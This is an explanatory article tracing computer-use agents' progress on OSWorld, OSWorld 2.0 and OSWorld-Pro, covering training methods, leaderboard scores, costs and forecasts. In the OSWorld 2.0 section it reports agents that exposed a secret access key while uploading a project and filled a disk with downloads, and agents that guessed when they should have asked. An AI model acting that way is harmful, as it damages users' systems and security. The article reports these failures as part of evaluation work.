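UI-TARS, which appeared a month after Aguvis, is the best test of whether Aguvis scored low because it used only screenshots. UI-TARS has the same restriction, and Qin and colleagues deliberately built it on the same Qwen2-VL models. With the 15-step limit, UI-TARS-72B scored 22.7% on OSWorld, more than twice Aguvis-72B's score. So an agent limited to screenshots could do considerably better with different training.

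One difference was the amount and variety of data. Qin and colleagues trained on about 50 billion tokens, including some 6 million software tutorials. They also trained the model on its own mistakes, because recorded demonstrations are usually free of errors and so don't show how to recover from one. The team ran UI-TARS on hundreds of virtual machines and had annotators mark where it went wrong. For each mistake, the annotators wrote the correct action and a suitable next step for an agent that had already made the mistake. If the agent had closed a page it was supposed to bookmark, for example, the next step would be to reopen it. Qin and colleagues then trained the model to prefer the corrected actions to the faulty ones, which raised the 72B model's score from 18.8% to 22.7%.

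The comparison with Aguvis isn't entirely fair, because Qin and colleagues scored some unfinished attempts generously. If UI-TARS asked the user for help or never declared the task finished, they counted this as an answer of "impossible", so it could get full marks on any of the 30 impossible tasks just by failing to finish. This could add at most about eight points, so it can't explain the whole 12-point lead over Aguvis-72B.

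OpenCUA, from the XLANG Lab and the company Moonshot AI, kept more of Aguvis's design. According to FriendliAI's copy of its documentation, *Installation & Download*, OpenCUA's developers recorded people working on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, turned the recordings into pyautogui actions, and generated an inner monologue for each trajectory. They pair every action with the last distinct screen before it began, because a later screenshot might already show the result of the action the model is supposed to predict.

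*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) lists several commercial agents among the systems that rely on visual input alone, including OpenAI's Operator, Anthropic's computer-use system and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This is good evidence that screenshots became a standard way for an agent to see a computer, though it doesn't show that adding text would no longer help.

Combining planning and grounding in one model has been less widely adopted. Agent S3's developers recommend using their agent framework with GPT-5 as the main model and a 7B version of UI-TARS for grounding, according to PyPI's *gui agents*. GPT-4o and Aguvis-7B were paired in the same way. This arrangement lets developers replace the planner whenever a better model comes out, without training the new one to click.

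Xiong is the last author of a 2025 paper on grounding, "Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis", and seven of Aguvis's nine authors worked on it. As the title indicates, the approach is to break interfaces into parts and generate training examples artificially. This suits grounding better than planning. A program that draws a button has the button's coordinates, so it can produce the correct answer along with the image, whereas a realistic multi-step task usually needs a person to carry it out.

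### Agents that also write code

Aguvis limits an agent's actions as well as restricting its input to screenshots. Its commands are lines of Python, but nearly all of them just move the mouse or press keys. Other agents write programs that do the work directly, which *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes as more efficient than simulating clicks. To rename 200 files, a GUI agent may have to repeat the same few actions 200 times, with a chance of error each time, while a short script can rename them all in one step.

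Xiong coauthored "CoAct-1: Computer-using agents with coding as actions" (2025), a paper on one such system. Agent S3 has an optional coding environment for jobs such as processing data and managing files. Coding could be a large advantage on OSWorld, since Epoch AI found that typed commands can replace much of the clicking in many of its tasks.

Agents that can write code still sometimes need screenshots. An agent can fill in a spreadsheet with a script, then look at the screen to check that the chart is readable. Many programs are also hard to control with code. The success of coding agents is therefore mainly evidence against relying on the mouse and keyboard for everything, and much weaker evidence against using screenshots to see the computer.

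## Scores since 2024 and forecasts of computer-use agents

### The record on OSWorld

The best agent completed 12.24% of OSWorld's tasks in April 2024, and the best score by August 2026 was 90.2%. The table shows the main steps in between, leaving out two records that lasted less than a week. From August 2025 on, the figures come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results.

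| Date | Success rate (%) | Agent | Step limit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 12.24 | GPT-4 | 15 | Original test, accessibility tree |
| Early 2025 | 38 | OpenAI's Operator | Set by OpenAI | Original test |
| **July 28, 2025** | | **OSWorld-Verified replaces the original** | | **Earlier scores not directly comparable** |
| August 4, 2025 | 60.8 | CoAct-1 | 150 | Can write code |
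| October 4, 2025 | 69.9 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 100 | Can write code, ten attempts per task |
| December 11, 2025 | 72.6 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 100 | Can write code, ten attempts per task |
| February 25, 2026 | 74.5 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | Can write code, one attempt |
| April 20, 2026 | 80.4 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 100 | No separate coding tool, average of two runs |
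| May 21, 2026 | 83.6 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | Can write code |
| July 25, 2026 | 90.2 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 100 | Can write code |

Some of the jump from 38% to 60.8% may come from the July 2025 repairs. Xie and colleagues ask users to compare results from the current version only with each other. Xiong coauthored CoAct-1, the first agent to lead on the repaired test.

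Scores also depend on how many steps an agent is allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. But extra steps can't explain most of the rise since 2024, because GBOX Agent reached 64.2% in November 2025 with the original limit of 15.

The harness could affect scores even more. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% on its own with 100 steps. It scored 51.0% when paired with Jedi-7B, a grounding model from Salesforce and the University of Hong Kong, and 56.0% inside the Agent S2.5 framework. By 2026 single models had caught up with most of the frameworks. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026, the second-highest score on the whole leaderboard, without a coding tool or an accessibility tree.

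### Passing the human score

Agent S3 was the first to score above the students' 72.36%, reaching 72.6% on December 11, 2025, about 20 months after OSWorld appeared. The margin is less than one task. Agent S3 made ten attempts at each task and selected one of them. With a single attempt, it averaged 66.0%. Making ten attempts is easy in a test but impractical for a real task such as sending an email, because every attempt would send the email again.

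February 25, 2026, is a better date for when agents passed the human baseline, because HIPPO Agent scored 74.5% that day with only one attempt. Single models without a coding tool passed it on April 20, when Holo3 scored 80.4% and Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1%. All of these dates depend on a human baseline measured before the repairs.

The company behind the 90.2% record sells software agents to businesses. Its founder, Sun Linjun, credits the harness, which splits up tasks, chooses tools and recovers from errors, more than the underlying model, according to 赵 (2026), in *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*, a Hangzhou news report. Sun also calls 90% the industry's accepted threshold between experimental and dependable agents. A single number is unlikely to mark such a threshold, because the harm a failure does varies so much between tasks. The agent's results were also uneven, with full marks on the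 24 operating-system tasks but an average of 78.81% on the 93 tasks that needed several programs.

### Forecasts and the rate of progress

In 2024, the best model tested on OSWorld scored 60 percentage points below the students. Measuring the rate of progress would have required at least one more result, taken at a different time under similar conditions. With only the 2024 gap to go on, agents could have been one year or twenty from catching up. The size of the gap also did not show how hard it would be to close. If many failures shared one cause, such as inaccurate clicking, fixing it could raise the score on many tasks at once.

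Whether progress has sped up depends on how it is measured. The record score rose by about 48 points in the 16 months to August 2025, or three points a month, and by about 29 points in the following year, or two and a half a month, which suggests that progress slowed slightly. But the failure rate fell by just over half in the first period, from 88% to 39%, and by about three quarters in the second, from 39% to 10%, so by that measure progress sped up. Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised probably cares more about the failure rate.

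Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues made a prominent forecast in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI development published in April 2025. They expected the agents of mid-2025 to score 65% on OSWorld, compared with 38% for Operator at the time. CoAct-1 came close with 60.8% in early August, and Agent S3 passed 65% on October 4. But the scenario described commercial assistants. Among single models without a coding tool, the best verified score in July 2025 was Claude Sonnet 4's 43.9%, and none passed 65% on the official leaderboard until Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in March 2026. The forecast was therefore too early by two to eight months, depending on what counts as an agent. That is a small error for a prediction of a 27-point rise, although the repairs to the test may have reduced it.

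At the end of July 2025, XLANG Lab described OSWorld as "far from saturated" and said agents had substantial room to improve before reaching human performance. This was a reasonable description of the scores at the time, but it was out of date in less than five months.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated that leading models had a horizon of about two minutes on OSWorld and WebArena, compared with an hour or more on many tests of coding and reasoning. METR suggested that poor tools for operating the screen might partly explain the gap.

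The two-minute figure roughly matches OSWorld's scores, since the best agents were then completing about half the tasks and the students' median time was 112 seconds. OSWorld has few long tasks, so an agent that completes nearly all the tasks in the test might have a horizon of half an hour or of several days.

### OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026, XLANG Lab released a test of longer tasks, which Xiong did not co-author. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the tasks in the original OSWorld.

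One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to read the reimbursement rules, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and look up the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email can arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user. Another AI model plays the user, using a fixed set of facts. To stop the tasks from breaking as websites change, the developers host their own versions of 31 sites, including a bank and a team chat.

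The workflows have an average of 27 checkpoints each, and the test produces two scores. The success rate counts only workflows in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoint credit the agent earns. Claude Opus 4.8 led in June with a success rate of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%, using screenshots and up to 500 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 13.0% and 49.5%.

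The partial score is an average, so an agent that scores about half may do much more of some workflows than of others. If an agent had the same chance of passing every checkpoint and its mistakes were independent, it would need to pass about 94% of checkpoints to complete 20.6% of workflows with 27 checkpoints each. Opus 4.8 had the same success rate with a much lower partial score, so its mistakes must be concentrated in some of the workflows. The partial score can also overstate the value of the work to the user, because an expense claim with the wrong total may be no better than none.

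Success rates fell as workflows got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of workflows that take a person under 45 minutes, and no model in that analysis completed any that take more than 163 minutes. But length can't be the only difficulty, since both models also failed most of the shorter workflows.

XLANG Lab and collaborators found that agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check the result. Basic clicking and coding were no longer the main problem. The agents spent less than 7% of their actions on recovering from or repairing mistakes. This agrees with Dong and colleagues, who found that failing to check results was the most common decisive mistake.

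Some OSWorld 2.0 tasks also include checks for harmful side effects, which the first test largely lacked. One agent uploaded a software project as requested but exposed a secret access key stored in it. Another saw that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk.

### What OpenAI's 72.6% measures

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and reported a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The comparable figure from June is 54.8%. Comparing the new score with Opus 4.8's 20.6%, which is not a partial score, would overstate the advance.

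Even those two aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports Astra's score of 72.6% on a later release of the test, from August, and only on the tasks that work without the internet. OpenAI ran the model in its own research environment or through its API, and reported the best result from any level of reasoning effort. It published neither a success rate nor a step limit for this result. On the same subset, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%, so Astra led the next-best model in that comparison by 2.4 points. Its score is also unrelated to the students' 72.36% on the first OSWorld, although the numbers nearly match.

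On December 5, 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, completing 44.33% of workflows with a partial score of 77.67%. A second entry for the same model at the same effort showed 31.43% and 68.31%. Snorkel AI, a research and data partner on the test, does not explain the difference of about 14 completed workflows. Even the lower result is well above the best result from June.

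Steel's OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, which collects results from several sources, lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a success rate of 41.7% and a partial score of 77.9%. But Anthropic changed some tasks and their grading for that run, so the scores can't show which model is ahead.

Two of the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were not on Snorkel AI's OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard in early December. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced improvements in coding, reasoning and vision on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. On Agents' Last Exam, another test that Snorkel AI lists under computer use, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 47.5% and Fable 5.2 scored 46.9%. Graphical software isn't the main tool in most of that test's public tasks, so it measures professional work with a computer more than skill at using a GUI.

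### OSWorld-Pro

An agent's high score on OSWorld might partly reflect familiarity with the benchmark's programs and version of Linux. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA provide some evidence on this with 305 new tasks, many of which use less common programs or other versions of Linux. Each task has about nine subgoals, and the agent must complete the earlier ones before the later ones.

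The scoring also differs. An AI model judges which subgoals the agent completed by reviewing the whole trajectory rather than inspecting the computer at the end. Its verdicts on subgoals matched those of human annotators 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second human.

Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of the tasks, compared with 83.4% success on OSWorld. Opus 4.8 did slightly better, at 77.7%, but with 305 tasks a difference of two points could easily be due to chance. Because both the tasks and the scoring changed, Opus 5's drop of about eight points doesn't show how much OSWorld's scripts overstate its ability.

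MiniMax M3, a downloadable model, scored 75.2% on OSWorld, eight points behind Opus 5, but 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro, 47 points behind. On the tasks with unfamiliar versions of Linux and desktop layouts, it scored 10.1%, compared with 74.7% for Opus 5. Wang and colleagues suggest that training data contain few such systems. Two agents with similar OSWorld scores can therefore differ greatly in how well they handle unfamiliar systems.

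Reviewing the whole trajectory also showed wasted steps that a final score does not reflect. In one task Opus 5 completed all the subgoals but got stuck several times, once for 59 steps of irrelevant actions.

### Two readings of the scores

On the optimistic reading, autonomous computer use is arriving. Agents' scores rose from 12% to above the human baseline in under two years, and single models soon matched the elaborate frameworks behind the first gains. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted for its computer use, the company's Greg Brockman said the "AGI era" had arrived, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

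The better evidence for this reading is that the skill carries over to new settings. In 2024, moving or covering a window cut GPT-4V's success rate by 60% to 80%. Two years later, Opus 5 could finish three-quarters of its tasks on versions of Linux that OSWorld doesn't include. Such agents are also becoming cheap enough that people might use them routinely. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, completed 74.4% of OSWorld-Pro's tasks at about 51 cents each.

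XLANG Lab and collaborators are sceptical that short tasks with scripted checks show how well an agent would do a day's work, and argue that high scores on them overstate real progress. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified and 20.6% on the longer test. At about $72 per attempt, it cost roughly $350 for each workflow it completed, not counting the time a person would need to check which ones had succeeded. An agent that fails most long jobs without noticing may save its user little work, even if it passes more than half of the checkpoints.

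These readings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of work. The OSWorld scores are good evidence that the best agents can do short, well-defined jobs in common programs about as reliably as the students in the 2024 study. The scores provide little evidence about work that lasts for hours, where the June results support the sceptics.

The main disagreement is about how long that will remain true. The best success rate on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 20.6% in June to somewhere between 31% and 44% by December, which suggests that scores on long workflows may rise as those on short ones did. Costs may also fall. On Steel's leaderboard, Simular, a company that helped develop the test, completed 28.25% of workflows at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed workflow. That is less than a sixth of the cost with Opus 4.8.

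However, the later runs used different releases and settings, and six months is a short period to extrapolate from. The last workflows may also be the hardest to automate, if they depend on noticing what nobody has mentioned or knowing when to ask. A useful next measurement would be the success rate on workflows longer than 163 minutes, with the same tasks, grader and step limit as in June. If that rate stayed near zero while the overall score rose, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.
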